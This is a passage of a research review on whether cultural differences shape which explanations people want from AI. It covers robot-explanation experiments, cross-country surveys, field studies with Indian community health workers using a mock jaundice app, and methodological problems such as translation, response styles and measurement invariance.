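Many of the remaining explanations gave causes that people rarely offer for one another's behaviour. One participant expected the robot to say that it had been programmed to separate light and dark laundry. Others mentioned sensors, a link to the user's smartwatch, or a request from the user. Programming and requests come from outside the robot, so people in any culture have an extra reason to cite external causes when they explain a machine's behaviour. Participants mentioned the user's requests less often when the robot looked more human, perhaps because they saw the Toyota machine as a tool and Nadine as someone with a social role.

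All the study's participants lived in the UK, and Kopecka and Such advise against applying the results to other countries. They also point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful. For example, an applicant may expect a form letter from her bank and still dislike it.

Other work suggests that people go quite far in treating machines as if they had minds. Thellman and de Graaf report in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that people interpret a robot's behaviour partly by assuming that it has beliefs about beliefs, such as a belief about what its user thinks. Robots arguably act only on simpler beliefs about their surroundings. An explanation that satisfied users by matching how they explain people could therefore describe a state that the robot does not have.

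Studies of self-driving cars have found that people are satisfied with explanations that cite a purpose, but all the participants were in the United States. Purposes are also hard to classify under the hypothesis, because a machine's goal is an inner state if it belongs to the machine, but an external fact if it is a task that someone else set.

A credit model has no face and does no chores, so people may be less inclined to treat it as a person. That inclination also seems to vary between countries. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot in their own language for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. They then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

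The average rating of how human the chatbot seemed was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If people apply human standards of explanation to whatever seems human, findings about how people explain one another's behaviour are more likely to carry over to machines in Indonesia than in Japan. This is a problem for Peters and Carman, because much of the research on attribution in collectivist cultures comes from East Asia. People in Japan and South Korea are thought to explain one another's behaviour differently from Americans, but participants from both countries fell into the same lower-scoring group as Americans.

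Ratings like these may exaggerate what people believe. Three quarters of participants rated the chatbot as conscious when the questionnaire raised the idea, but fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked in open questions what had made it seem human or not. Participants instead mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their perspective and how fast it replied. Someone can find a chatbot humanlike in these ways without expecting it to explain itself by citing its beliefs.

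### Cognitive style and preferences for robot explanations

Hana Kopecka, Jose Such and Michael Luck have come closest to testing whether the psychological differences behind the hypothesis affect which explanations people want from a machine. In *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024), they reported that people with a holistic cognitive style preferred explanations that cited a goal, while those with an analytic style preferred ones that cited a belief.

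This result neither confirms nor contradicts Peters and Carman's hypothesis, because goals and beliefs are both inner states, so the comparison was between two internalist explanations. But a robot's goal is usually also the task its owner gave it, and some of Peters and Carman's externalist wordings cite a task. If goals are read as tasks, holistic thinkers' preference for goals fits the hypothesis.

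The researchers saw reasons to expect the opposite. A belief often describes the robot's surroundings, which holistic thinkers are thought to notice, while a goal draws attention to the robot itself. When Kopecka, Such and Luck returned to the question in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (2024), they therefore predicted that cognitive style would matter but did not predict the direction of the effect.

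This time, 468 people in the UK read about 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation. They rated how useful each explanation was for understanding the action, from 1 (not useful) to 7 (very useful). Each person saw seven explanations of each type. In the table, the wording of the belief explanation comes from the questionnaire, and the other explanations are illustrations. The right-hand column shows the median total for each type divided by seven.

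| Type | Why did the robot prepare a meal? | Typical rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | It was close to a usual mealtime, and the robot's goal was to feed the household. | 6.0 |
| Belief | "It was close to a usual mealtime." | 5.4 |
| Goal | Its goal was to feed the household. | 5.1 |
| Baseline | It prepared a meal. | 2.9 |

The difference between belief and goal explanations was not statistically significant. Hybrid explanations, which give both a belief and a goal, came first or joint first for 64 per cent of participants, so it is less important to know which single reason a holistic thinker would choose.

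The questionnaire measured two aspects of holistic style separately. One was whether people attribute behaviour to the interaction between an actor and the surroundings, instead of to the actor alone. People who attributed it to the interaction found hybrid explanations somewhat more useful. This fits the idea that people who consider more causes want explanations that include more of them, as the Malaysian students did in Klein and colleagues' experiments.

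The other aspect was whether people attend to the whole or to the parts. Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the baseline from their other ratings to remove the effect of a general liking for robot explanations. On the adjusted scores, people who attended to the whole appeared to benefit less from belief and hybrid explanations.

This finding is weaker than it looks. Before the adjustment, ratings of belief and hybrid explanations hardly varied with attention. Almost all of the adjusted difference arose because people who attended to the whole tended to rate the baseline higher, and that tendency was not itself significant. The data therefore give little reason to think holistic thinkers dislike hearing about a robot's beliefs. Neither aspect of style predicted the unadjusted ratings of belief or goal explanations, so the pattern from the earlier paper did not clearly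 reappear.

Attitudes to the robot had a more consistent effect. People who viewed it favourably gave higher ratings to every type of explanation, including the baseline, which explained nothing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research in which people in Asian countries were more likely to see AI as beneficial to society, so higher satisfaction with explanations in one of those countries might only reflect enthusiasm for AI. The same paper cites a study in which gender, age and education had more to do with attitudes to AI than national culture did.

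Differences among people in the UK cannot show why countries differ. Even if holistic thinkers in Manchester prefer hybrid explanations, people in Seoul might prefer something else because of their experience with banks, robots or official letters. Kopecka and colleagues restricted their sample to one country because national context can affect both cognitive style and views of robots. They described the study as part of a wider cross-cultural project, but Kopecka's listed publications do not appear to include a comparison between countries.

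### Experiments that compare countries

Several experiments have compared how people in different countries respond to AI, but none asked participants to judge different explanations of the same decision. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou et al., 2025) came closest, measuring how much people in four countries valued explanations relative to other things an AI system might offer.

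Researchers ran a discrete choice experiment with 829 participants in the United States, Germany, Australia and China. In this method, people choose repeatedly between two options with different features, which lets researchers calculate how much each feature influenced the choices. Each participant imagined dealing with AI in one of three settings: medical treatment, education or a bank's loan assessment. They then made 11 choices between two systems. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness, dignity or transparency.

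Transparency ranked third overall, behind privacy and fairness, but the preference for it was mild. According to the model's coefficients, people would choose a system offering transparency over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity, the principle they valued least, about 54 per cent of the time. For privacy, the figure would be about 56 per cent.

The weight participants gave to transparency did not differ significantly from the average in any of the four countries. Chinese participants gave less weight than others to privacy and to avoiding harm, so transparency ranked second among their priorities, after fairness. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the countries value transparency equally, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. The estimated weight in China was 0.06 below the average, a large difference compared with the overall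 weight of 0.16.

The larger problem is that transparency covered three promises: that the system was transparent in how it functioned, that its decisions came with an explanation in simple terms, and that its source code and use of data were public. A participant could have chosen it for the public code without caring about the explanation. Fairness, the most valued principle in the loan setting, included the possibility of appealing against a decision. The experiment therefore cannot show whether loan applicants cared more about avoiding discrimination or about being able to appeal, or how either compared with getting an explanation alone.

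Carroll and colleagues also grouped participants by their preferences. The largest group, 47 per cent of the sample, showed almost no preference between principles apart from a slight one for responsibility, which included developers' legal liability. Chinese participants were more likely than others to be in this group. The researchers suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who clicked through the choices without much thought would have produced a similar pattern, so the result is poor evidence that Chinese users are indifferent to explanations.

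Research on humanlike chatbots is relevant to how machoine explanations are worded. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States one of four versions of a chatbot. They separately varied its presentation, for example with a human name, an informal tone and emojis, and how warm and sociable it was. The version that was humanlike in both ways scored 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale of humanlikeness than the plainest version. In separate analyses by country, the increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

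Across the whole sample, making the chatbot more humanlike did not increase trust. In a game where participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, the average amounts were almost identical for the most and least humanlike versions. The effect may differ between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after talking to humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less after talking to one that had a human name and an informal tone but kept to the facts. Each version was tested with about 100 people per country, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these patterns exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about any country.

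These chatbots talked about everyday subjects and did not have to justify decisions. Still, the experiment shows why the mental verbs in Peters and Carman's examples could make users' reactions hard to interpret. If Japanese users disliked the message that Wiski "thinks" an exercise suits them, they might want an external reason, as the hypothesis predicts, or they might only dislike software that presents itself as a person. In the second case, removing the mental verb would solve the problem, and the bank could keep using feature weights.

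Peters and Carman cite evidence that East Asians prefer indirect communication that depends on context. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) examined what Japanese and American participants did with drafts written by AI. Some drafts used a high-context style, which leaves much for the reader to infer, and others used a low-context style, which spells things out.

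Japanese participants kept more of the high-context drafts than of the low-context ones, with average retention scores of 0.904 and 0.869. Americans' scores did not differ significantly between the two, at 0.937 for high-context drafts and 0.945 for low-context ones. Both groups kept nearly everything, which left little room for a preference to show.

The Japanese result makes it plausible that an explanation's style matters as well as its content. But it may not carry over to refusal letters, because people have to answer for the tone of an email they send, while a refused applicant reads a letter somebody else wrote. The preference might also conflict with the purpose of an explanation, since a refusal that hints at its reasons could seem considerate but leave the applicant unsure what to correct.

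### How direct is the evidence?

A direct test of the hypothesis would give people in different cultures internalist and externalist explanations of the same machine decision and compare how satisfied they were. Peters and Carman had no data from such a test, and nobody appears to have published one since. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes direct cross-cultural studies as scarce even on the much broader subject of what people want from AI.

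Indirect tests examine one part of the argument, such as whether cognitive style affects which robot explanations people prefer. Analogies come from related subjects, such as conversational chatbots or how people explain one another's behaviour.

| Kind of evidence | Source | What people did | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | None found | – | – |
| Indirect test | Kopecka and colleagues | Rated explanations of a robot's actions | One country, and no clear contrast between internalist and externalist |
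| Indirect test | Kopecka and Such | Wrote the explanations they expected from a robot | One country, and expectations instead of preferences |
| Indirect test | Carroll and colleagues | Chose between AI systems in four countries | Explanations combined with public source code |
| Analogy | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Talked to chatbots in up to ten countries | No explanations of decisions |
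| Analogy | *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* | Edited AI drafts in Japanese and American styles | No explanations of decisions |
| Analogy | Attribution research | Explained the behaviour of people and animals | No machines |

A direct test would not be especially difficult to run, since Kopecka and colleagues recruited hundreds of people online and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reached ten countries through a survey company. Researchers could show the four versions of the loan refusal to people in countries such as India, South Korea, Germany and the United States. If Indians and Koreans favoured the bank's rule over feature weights more strongly than Germans and Americans did, with or without the mental verb, Peters and Carman's prediction would have its first direct support. If only the verb made a difference, designers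 would need to rethink how human their software sounds, but could keep the same type of explanation.

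## What do people outside Western countries say they need from an explanation?

In the experiments described so far, participants either rated explanations written by researchers or chose between systems that researchers had described. Interviews and field studies can uncover needs that researchers did not anticipate. For example, a health worker using an app to assess a baby may care less about how the app reached its answer than about what to tell the mother.

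The most detailed study of this kind took place in rural India, where community health workers visit people at home to give basic care and advice. India's main programme has more than a million of these workers, known as ASHAs. They are local women who receive two to four weeks of training (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026).

### A mock app for detecting jaundice

In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 health workers in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states. All were women aged 30 to 54, with an average of 14 years in the job. Twenty-eight had a high-school education or less, and most had never heard of AI.

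Each woman used a tablet to photograph a life-size doll that the researchers had coloured yellow to look like a baby with jaundice. The app then showed a grade for the jaundice and two explanations of the grade, one after the other. The researchers had picked the grade beforehand, so no model was running. They based the explanations on Kramer's rule, a medical guide that judges jaundice by how far the yellowness has spread from the head towards the palms and soles.

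The explanations were simplified LIME and SHAP pictures. In the LIME version, shading marked the parts of the body that had counted most towards the grade. The SHAP version showed three copies of the photograph, one for each possible grade, with coloured boxes on the parts that had counted more or less. The researchers translated the text into Hindi and kept revising the pictures as the interviews went on, but most of the women still struggled to understand the explanations.

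| On the screen | What it meant | How some workers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaded parts of the body | These parts counted most towards the grade | These parts have jaundice |
| The original photo beside marked copies | This is the photo you took | This is another baby, or the same baby at another stage |
| A colour scale from low to high | How much each part counted | How severe the jaundice is |
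| A confidence of 95 per cent | How sure the model is of the grade | The baby's temperature in Fahrenheit |
| Copies of decreasing size | Decreasing confidence | Children of different ages |

Only one of the 35 people could make good use of the colour scale. The others relied on the meanings they knew from public health materials, where green meant safe, yellow a warning and red danger. These colours have much the same meanings on traffic lights in Europe, so the difficulty may not reflect a cultural difference.

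The design probably added to the confusion. Staff at a local partner organisation had warned that red would suggest danger, so the researchers used yellow for the parts that counted most. Because the app was about a disease that turns the skin yellow, parents in the United States might well have taken the shading for a symptom too. Later versions used outlines, shapes and labels without colour. Okolo and colleagues write in their discussion that removing colour drastically improved understanding, but in their detailed findings only a few women came closer to the intended meaning, and most still saw the marked parts as symptoms.

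The trouble with numbers more likely came from schooling, since many of the women read −0.000010 as 10. Translation also affected how one woman understood the app. The closest Hindi word for "predicted" can also mean "prophecy", which led her to the sensible conclusion that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one.

Okolo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the problem lay in their pictures, the difficulty of the subject, or LIME and SHAP themselves. Any of the three could cause trouble in other countries too.

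### What the health workers wanted

The women nevertheless strongly favoured explanations, as long as they could understand them. They wanted the app to name the symptoms behind its grade instead of highlighting the areas the model had used. Many hoped to learn from it, since their medical training had been short. They also wanted something to show families, to prove that the app had not decided at random and to persuade parents to see a doctor. One warned against too much detail, which "would cause the villagers to worry or panic".

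The women's work explains their request for symptoms at least as well as their culture does. A good message might say that the yellowness has reached the baby's feet, which counts as severe. This preference seems to fit Peters and Carman's prediction that people in collectivist cultures will want externalist explanations, since symptoms are facts about the baby, not the model. But a midwife in Glasgow would probably ask for the same thing, because her job is to treat babies.

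Their work also helps to explain why they wanted explanations. Several compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, which they used every day without knowing how it worked. One said of such machines, "They just do." For their own purposes, they cared more about what a device did than how it did it. But some accepted that they had to understand the result well enough to explain it to other people. A bank clerk who has to tell a customer why the computer refused her loan is in a similar position.

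The women may have overstated their enthusiasm out of politeness. Three researchers, who had just demonstrated the app, attended each interview, along with someone from the organisation that had recruited the women. However, one woman called both explanations very confusing and said that the researchers should remove them unless health workers could understand them.

### How health workers explain advice to others

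How health workers explain things themselves matters if they are to pass on a machine's reasons. Sehgal and colleagues studied this with 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan. A member of a partner organisation handed each worker a phone without warning and said that a woman wanted advice. The caller was an actor following a script about either birth spacing or sterilisation. The researchers asked for consent only after the call, and deleted the recording if a worker declined.

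The workers often failed to address the caller's concern. They repeated health risks, denied that there was a problem, promised help without saying what kind, or listed contraceptives without explaining them. One caller asked who would look after her children while she recovered from the operation, and the worker assumed her eldest daughter and in-laws would do it. Another asked how to convince her husband and mother-in-law. The worker assured her several times that "we will explain to them", then asked if there was any other problem. Some workers did better, including one who described several methods and offered to speak to the mother-in-law herself.

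The study is not direct evidence of what patients want from AI, because no machine made a decision in these calls and the researchers had written the caller's concerns in advance. It does suggest that a good explanation could fail to reach patients, since a health worker who receives a list of reasons from an app might pass on only the list.

Sehgal and colleagues also describe a study in which Goldwater and others asked 146 ASHAs in Bihar why a woman might reject their advice. The ASHAs often mentioned family pressure, household norms and community beliefs, but when asked how they would counsel her, they often cited the health benefits instead. They explained her behaviour by her circumstances, as psychologists would expect in India, but left those circumstances out of the explanations they gave her. One possible reason is that their training concentrates on medical facts. The result weakens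 Peters and Carman's inference from how people explain behaviour to which explanations they want.

At the end of each session in Rajasthan, the worker tried a chatbot that played a patient so she could practise giving advice. Several workers suggested playing its voice to family members. Like the women in Uttar Pradesh, they saw a machine as a way to persuade people who did not always listen to them. Culture may be part of the reason, because both groups worked in communities where husbands and in-laws have a strong say over women's decisions. But this concerns who has authority in a household, and has little to do with whether people prefer internalist or externalist reasons.

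Style may matter to health workers as well. Sehgal and colleagues summarise a study by Wadhwa and others in which ASHAs preferred a chatbot to give health information as stories rather than plain facts. When the situation was ambiguous, the stories also made them more likely to rely on the chatbot uncritically. The study included only ASHAs, so it cannot show whether health workers elsewhere would like stories less.

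### The authority of AI in India

Many of the women in Uttar Pradesh treated the app's grade as a fact. "A machine can never be wrong," one said. When an explanation clashed with what they knew about jaundice, they doubted their own knowledge instead of the app. Sehgal and colleagues write that Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) had already found that ASHAs knew little about AI but often thought it infallible.

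Kapania and colleagues (2022), whose work Okolo and colleagues cite, call this AI authority, meaning that AI has a power to influence what people do that seems legitimate even without adequate evidence of what it can do. They interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2 per cent said they would accept decisions made by AI. They identified four attitudes that leave people vulnerable: faith in the system, forgiveness of its mistakes, self-blame when it fails, and gratitude for having it. Someone with these attitudes might be satisfied with almost any explanation.

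The study covered only India, so it cannot show that this deference is specifically Indian. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) gives a partly material reason for the deference. Many of its interviewees said Indians saw public AI projects as a modern way to fix long-standing inefficiency in delivering services. People who have spent years dealing with slow or unfair officials might welcome a machine in any country.

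Western and non-Western users also share some misplaced trust in chatbots. In interviews in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the sources it cited. A few of the Americans asked developers for more documentation and training. This might reflect a cultural expectation that companies should explain themselves, or just more experience with the products.

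What people say about AI can also differ from what they do. Participants in a Singapore experiment, *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), said they trusted fact checks from the government most and those from AI least. Yet they followed the AI's labels most, with an average adherence of 0.68, against 0.61 for news outlets and 0.58 for the government. The experiment did not test explanations, but its results are a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people what they need.

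### What developers say about their users

For *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 people who build AI tools for social problems in poorer countries. Three were from Uganda, two from Nigeria, and one each from Kenya, Botswana, Brazil and Colombia. The other three were American. All 12 thought explainable AI would help their work, but only three used it.

The developers' accounts of what users need are second-hand, and sometimes reflect what suits the developers. Several thought that users should know about the data behind a system but did not need to know how the model worked. A developer of tools for distributing aid wanted policymakers to have "a general sense" of the algorithm and feel comfortable with it. This developer did not expect them to understand decisions about individuals, though a family refused aid would probably want to know why.

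Okolo and Lin distinguish direct users, who operate a system or act on its output, from indirect users, who are affected by the results. In lending, the banker is a direct user and the borrower is an indirect user. The developers they interviewed mostly dealt with direct users and found it hard to involve indirect users, so the interviews provide little evidence about what rejected loan applicants need from an explanation.

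Two developers described how hard it was to explain a model's output to policymakers and bankers who knew little about AI. These users are unlikely to have trouble reading. One of the developers, from Colombia, added that even people with engineering backgrounds struggled to understand the models. Unfamiliarity with AI is enough to explain this difficulty, as it would be in London or New York.

A Kenyan developer studying gender bias in machine translation of Ugandan languages found that LIME and SHAP missed too much to show whether a gender-neutral sentence had been translated correctly into a gendered one. An explanation method that works well in English may need changes for such languages, regardless of how their speakers think about causes and reasons.

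### Children and parents in eight countries

Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, aimed to include people whom technology research usually neglects. Their 49 participants were parents and children aged 11 to 17 from Indonesia, Iran, Japan, India, Singapore, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. In two online workshops, they learned to program Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, discussed the effects of technology on society, and described their ideal assistant.

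Half of the participants who gave their background came from non-WEIRD countries, but the paper reports no comparison between them and the rest. It compares children with parents, men with women, and programmers with beginners. For example, children found Alexa warmer and more humanlike than parents did, but more often wanted their ideal assistant to seem artificial.

When workshop participants said why their trust in such assistants had changed, they most often mentioned where the information came from, such as the internet or data from people. Van Brummelen and colleagues therefore recommend that designers make sources clear. Nobody in the workshops had to judge an explanation of a decision, so this evidence is indirect. The paper also gives no reason to think that knowing the source matters more in one culture than in another.

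Language made a larger difference. Before the workshops, the 38 people who normally used voice assistants in their first language rated Alexa's correctness at 4.03 out of 5, while the eight who used another language rated it at 3.00. Van Brummelen and colleagues suspect that the software misunderstood accents, which would give people of any culture good reason to doubt its answers. But eight people is a very small group, and they may also have differed from the others in country or income.

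The workshops were in English, and each family needed a computer and an internet connection. An Indian teenager who met these conditions may have had more in common with the Canadians on the call than with a health worker in rural Uttar Pradesh. *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024) compared more similar groups. It asked 26 young people in the New York area and 28 in Bangalore how they decided which online content to trust, and most in each city were already familiar with AI. This similarity makes it easier to see whether country matters, although trusting a post online is different from accepting the reasons for a refusal.

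### Culture or material conditions?

Culture is seldom the only explanation for these findings, and other explanations are often better. Okolo's *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (2023) argues that poor internet connections, little knowledge of AI and scarce computing resources make XAI harder to use in low-resource settings "regardless of location", and that cultural differences can compound these problems. The George Institute for Global Health's *AI designs Community health workers* (2025), an account of designing AI tools with Indian health workers, likewise links the workers' needs to an underfunded and fragmented health system.

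Okolo says that people often share phones in cultures that put collective interests before individual privacy. They may also share them because phones are expensive. Either way, a woman whose loan refusal arrives on the family phone may want an explanation that does not reveal her debts to her relatives.

People's needs probably also depend on what they can do after a refusal. People interviewed for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* described entirely closed systems, with no outside access to the data or documentation. Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues (2022) argued in *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI* that India's institutions for holding such systems to account were weak or absent. They proposed research with marginalised communities, possibly on bank loans and the distribution of seeds to farmers, but had no results yet.

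An applicant who cannot appeal might want a very detailed explanation because it is her only protection. She might equally lose interest in explanations because she can do nothing with them. Either reaction would make sense in any country with the same institutions.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by showing the jaundice app to care workers in England with similar schooling, and to doctors in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh. If the care workers made the same mistakes and the doctors did not, education and medical training would explain the mistakes better than culture would.

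Changes over time may also help show where these needs come from, since needs caused by unfamiliarity should fade as people use AI tools, while cultural preferences should last longer. Health workers in India now have more contact with AI than the women in the jaundice study did. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that uses a language model to answer these workers' questions, with human experts involved.

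### What small samples can show

Interview studies are good at discovering problems that someone writing a questionnaire would be unlikely to guess, such as people reading a confidence score as a baby's temperature. A rating scale would not have revealed this. Interviews can also show how a misunderstanding arises, because the researcher can ask what a person thinks a picture means and follow up on the answer.

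These small studies are much worse at showing how common a need is, unless nearly everyone gives the same answer. If the 35 women in Uttar Pradesh had been a random sample, the fact that only one could use the colour scale would imply that at most about 15 per cent of similar workers could. The same calculation for the three out of 12 developers who used XAI gives a range of about 5 to 57 per cent. But neither sample was random. A local organisation found the health workers, and Okolo and Lin recruited developers through social media, email lists and direct invitations.

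Interviews can also give too favourable a picture. In an interview in Rajasthan, one worker correctly described the risks of becoming pregnant again too soon, but during the call she had twice told a woman with a nine-month-old baby that there was no harm in it. Some workers seemed to think the study was a government evaluation.

The main problem is the lack of a comparison, which a larger sample from one country would not solve. The studies are also not fully independent, because Chinasa Okolo wrote or co-wrote four of the works described here, including the jaundice study and the interviews with developers.

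No comparable field studies of people using or receiving explanations turned up for Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. For Africa and Latin America, the closest evidence is what developers said about their users. The Alexa workshops included Iran, Indonesia and Singapore, but the paper gives no separate results for them. Most direct evidence from users outside the West therefore comes from India, and the most detailed comes from women doing the same job in its rural north.

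## How can a cultural difference be told apart from a flaw in the comparison?

Showing the jaundice app to care workers in England and doctors in Lucknow would supply the comparison that the Indian field studies lack. But if the two groups rated its explanations differently, the cause could be culture, a poor translation, different habits in filling in questionnaires, or an older group of participants in one country. Researchers can also wrongly attribute a real difference between countries to culture.

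### Translation

A fluent translation can still change the meaning of a question. A German version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale could translate "satisfying" as *zufriedenstellend* or as *befriedigend*, which is also the name of a middling school grade. If it used *befriedigend*, a German and an American who felt the same about an explanation might rate it differently.

The traditional safeguard is back translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language so that researchers can compare the two versions. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe a problem that this check would probably miss. A survey in five countries asked people how proud they were of their country's social security system, and many Mexicans thought the phrase meant public safety. The phrase could be translated into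 Spanish and back unchanged. The misunderstanding emerged only when a researcher added a follow-up question about what people had in mind.

Leitgöb and colleagues recommend having two translators work independently, then settle each item with a reviewer and test the translated questions on the people who will answer them. Follow-up questions help even when the translation is good. In a study of 3,695 people in six countries, Canadians and Americans associated "civil disobedience" with violence, while Danes, Germans, Hungarians and Spaniards did not.

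Sometimes the idea behind a question doesn't carry over to another culture. *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces* (2024) tested German and Japanese versions of a questionnaire about how people perceive voice assistants. Both versions fitted the data about as well as the English original on most measures, but checking only the overall fit would have missed a problem in the Japanese version. Answers to its items on the assistant's flexibility had very little consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.25). The items on whether the assistant was interpretive or literal, and spontaneous or predetermined, were especially weak. The translation may be at fault, or Japanese users may not group these qualities together.

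Rewording an item within one language carries a similar risk. In the sixth item of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, respondents rate whether an explanation is useful to their own goals, but *Explaining AI Without Code* replaced these with "the intended goals". A borrower who was refused a loan could disagree with the original statement and agree with the new one if she takes "the intended goals" to mean the bank's rather than her own.

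### Response style

People use rating scales differently, whatever the question. Some tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence), some favour the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, cites research finding more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Acquiescence is also more common among older people and those with less education.

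The Explanation Satisfaction Scale does not guard against this habit because all eight statements are favourable to the explanation. Someone who agreed strongly with everything would get the highest possible score. Including unfavourable statements would help to distinguish people who are satisfied with an explanation from those who tend to agree with any statement.

Studies disagree about whether people in collectivist cultures favour the middle of the scale, so researchers can't assume that they do and apply a standard correction. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* notes that Americans may choose the ends more often than Japanese respondents do. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* likewise links extreme answers to cultures that favour self-reliance. But research by Lamm and Keller, cited in *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports*,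 found more extreme answers in settings where people see themselves as interdependent. People also tend to give more middling answers when a questionnaire is in English than when it is in their native language.

Researchers therefore have to measure response style in the people they are studying. They can include unrelated statements and count how often each person agrees or picks an endpoint. They can also avoid rating scales. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, lists a study with 26 collaborators that compared rating with ranking as ways to reduce such bias. If people choose between two explanations, differences in how they use a scale can't affect their answers. But choosing requires comparing, and the difference that Klein and colleagues found between Malaysians and Americans depended on comparison.

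### Unlike samples

Online survey companies reach different kinds of people in different countries. In Carroll and colleagues' four-country experiment on ethical principles, the American participants had an average age of 42.0 and the Chinese participants 32.5. Thirty per cent of the Americans were under 35, compared with 67 per cent of the Chinese. A difference between the two groups could therefore be generational rather than cultural.

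Larger surveys have the same problem. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries and describes the sample as nationally representative. But all the Nigerians surveyed were under 35, and only 56 people were from Cameroon. About 55 per cent of the Americans were aged 18 to 24, compared with 18 per cent of the South Koreans. Weighting can make an underrepresented group count for more, but it can't supply the opinions of older Nigerians, because the sample includes none.

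Van Liemt and colleagues used English for the survey in India and Nigeria because both countries are multilingual. This excluded people who could not read English and may also have made the remaining participants' ratings more moderate.

One remedy is to match participants on age, education and experience with AI. A difference that remains after matching is more likely to be related to the country. But matched samples may represent neither population, since Indians who resemble American office workers in all these respects are unusual in India. A bank choosing a letter for all its customers in India would need a broader sample.

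### Country as a stand-in for culture

Even perfectly matched samples come from countries with different institutions, and each country contains several cultures. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that within the United States, African Americans and Latinos tend to choose the ends of rating scales, while Asian Americans tend to choose the middle.

People don't necessarily identify their culture with their country. Van Liemt and colleagues asked participants to pick the three social identities that mattered most to their culture. Overall, 48 per cent chose religion or tradition and 36 per cent chose nationality. In Nigeria, 70 per cent chose ethnicity or tribe and only 27 per cent chose nationality, so a study that recorded participants only as "Nigerian" would have missed the identity that most of them chose.

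Many researchers use a person's country to infer their culture, relying on the dimensions developed by Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Each country has a score on each dimension, and Hofstede derived the original scores from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. Critics, including the management scholar Brendan McSweeney, object that the staff of one company cannot represent a nation, and that questions about work cannot capture its whole culture. The original data are also more than half a century old, and the experiments in Hong Kong suggest that habits of explanation may change in less time than that.

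A more basic problem is that the scores describe countries rather than individuals, as Hofstede himself stressed. Giving every Korean in a study the same individualism score ignores the differences between them. In a comparison of two countries, the score adds no information beyond which country each person is from. If Americans and Koreans preferred different explanations, individualism scores would "predict" the difference perfectly, but any other measure that differs between the two countries, such as average rainfall, would predict it equally well.

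The alternative is to measure several cultural variables in each person. Participants could report how self-reliant they feel, how closely bound to others they feel, how much they defer to authority and how religious they are. Researchers could then check whether any of these variables predicts a preference for externalist explanations within each country, and whether adjusting for it shrinks the gap between countries. If interdependence explains the gap, Koreans who differ in interdependence should also differ in how strongly they prefer externalist explanations.

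*Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* comes close to this design, although it concerns how people answer surveys. It related acquiescence to several aspects of how people see themselves, both among individuals and across cultures. With one type of question, acquiescence was strongest among people who saw themselves as both self-reliant and connected to others. A single score from individualist to collectivist could not represent that combination.

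*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) measured interdependence in individuals and found that it correlated with trust in AI at 0.38. This might mean that people who feel bound to others trust AI more, but it could also arise because people who tend to agree with statements score higher on both questionnaires. Personal measures of culture therefore need the same checks as measures of satisfaction.

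### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the same answer reflects the same underlying attitude in every group compared. Researchers usually test for it with a model of how an attitude produces an answer:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the person's answer to one item, such as "the explanation is satisfying", and η (eta) is her actual satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly. The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the answer rises when satisfaction rises by one unit. The intercept, τ (tau), is the answer expected when η is zero, and researchers often set zero at the average level of satisfaction. The random error, ε (epsilon), is the difference between the person's actual answer and the answer expected from her satisfaction.

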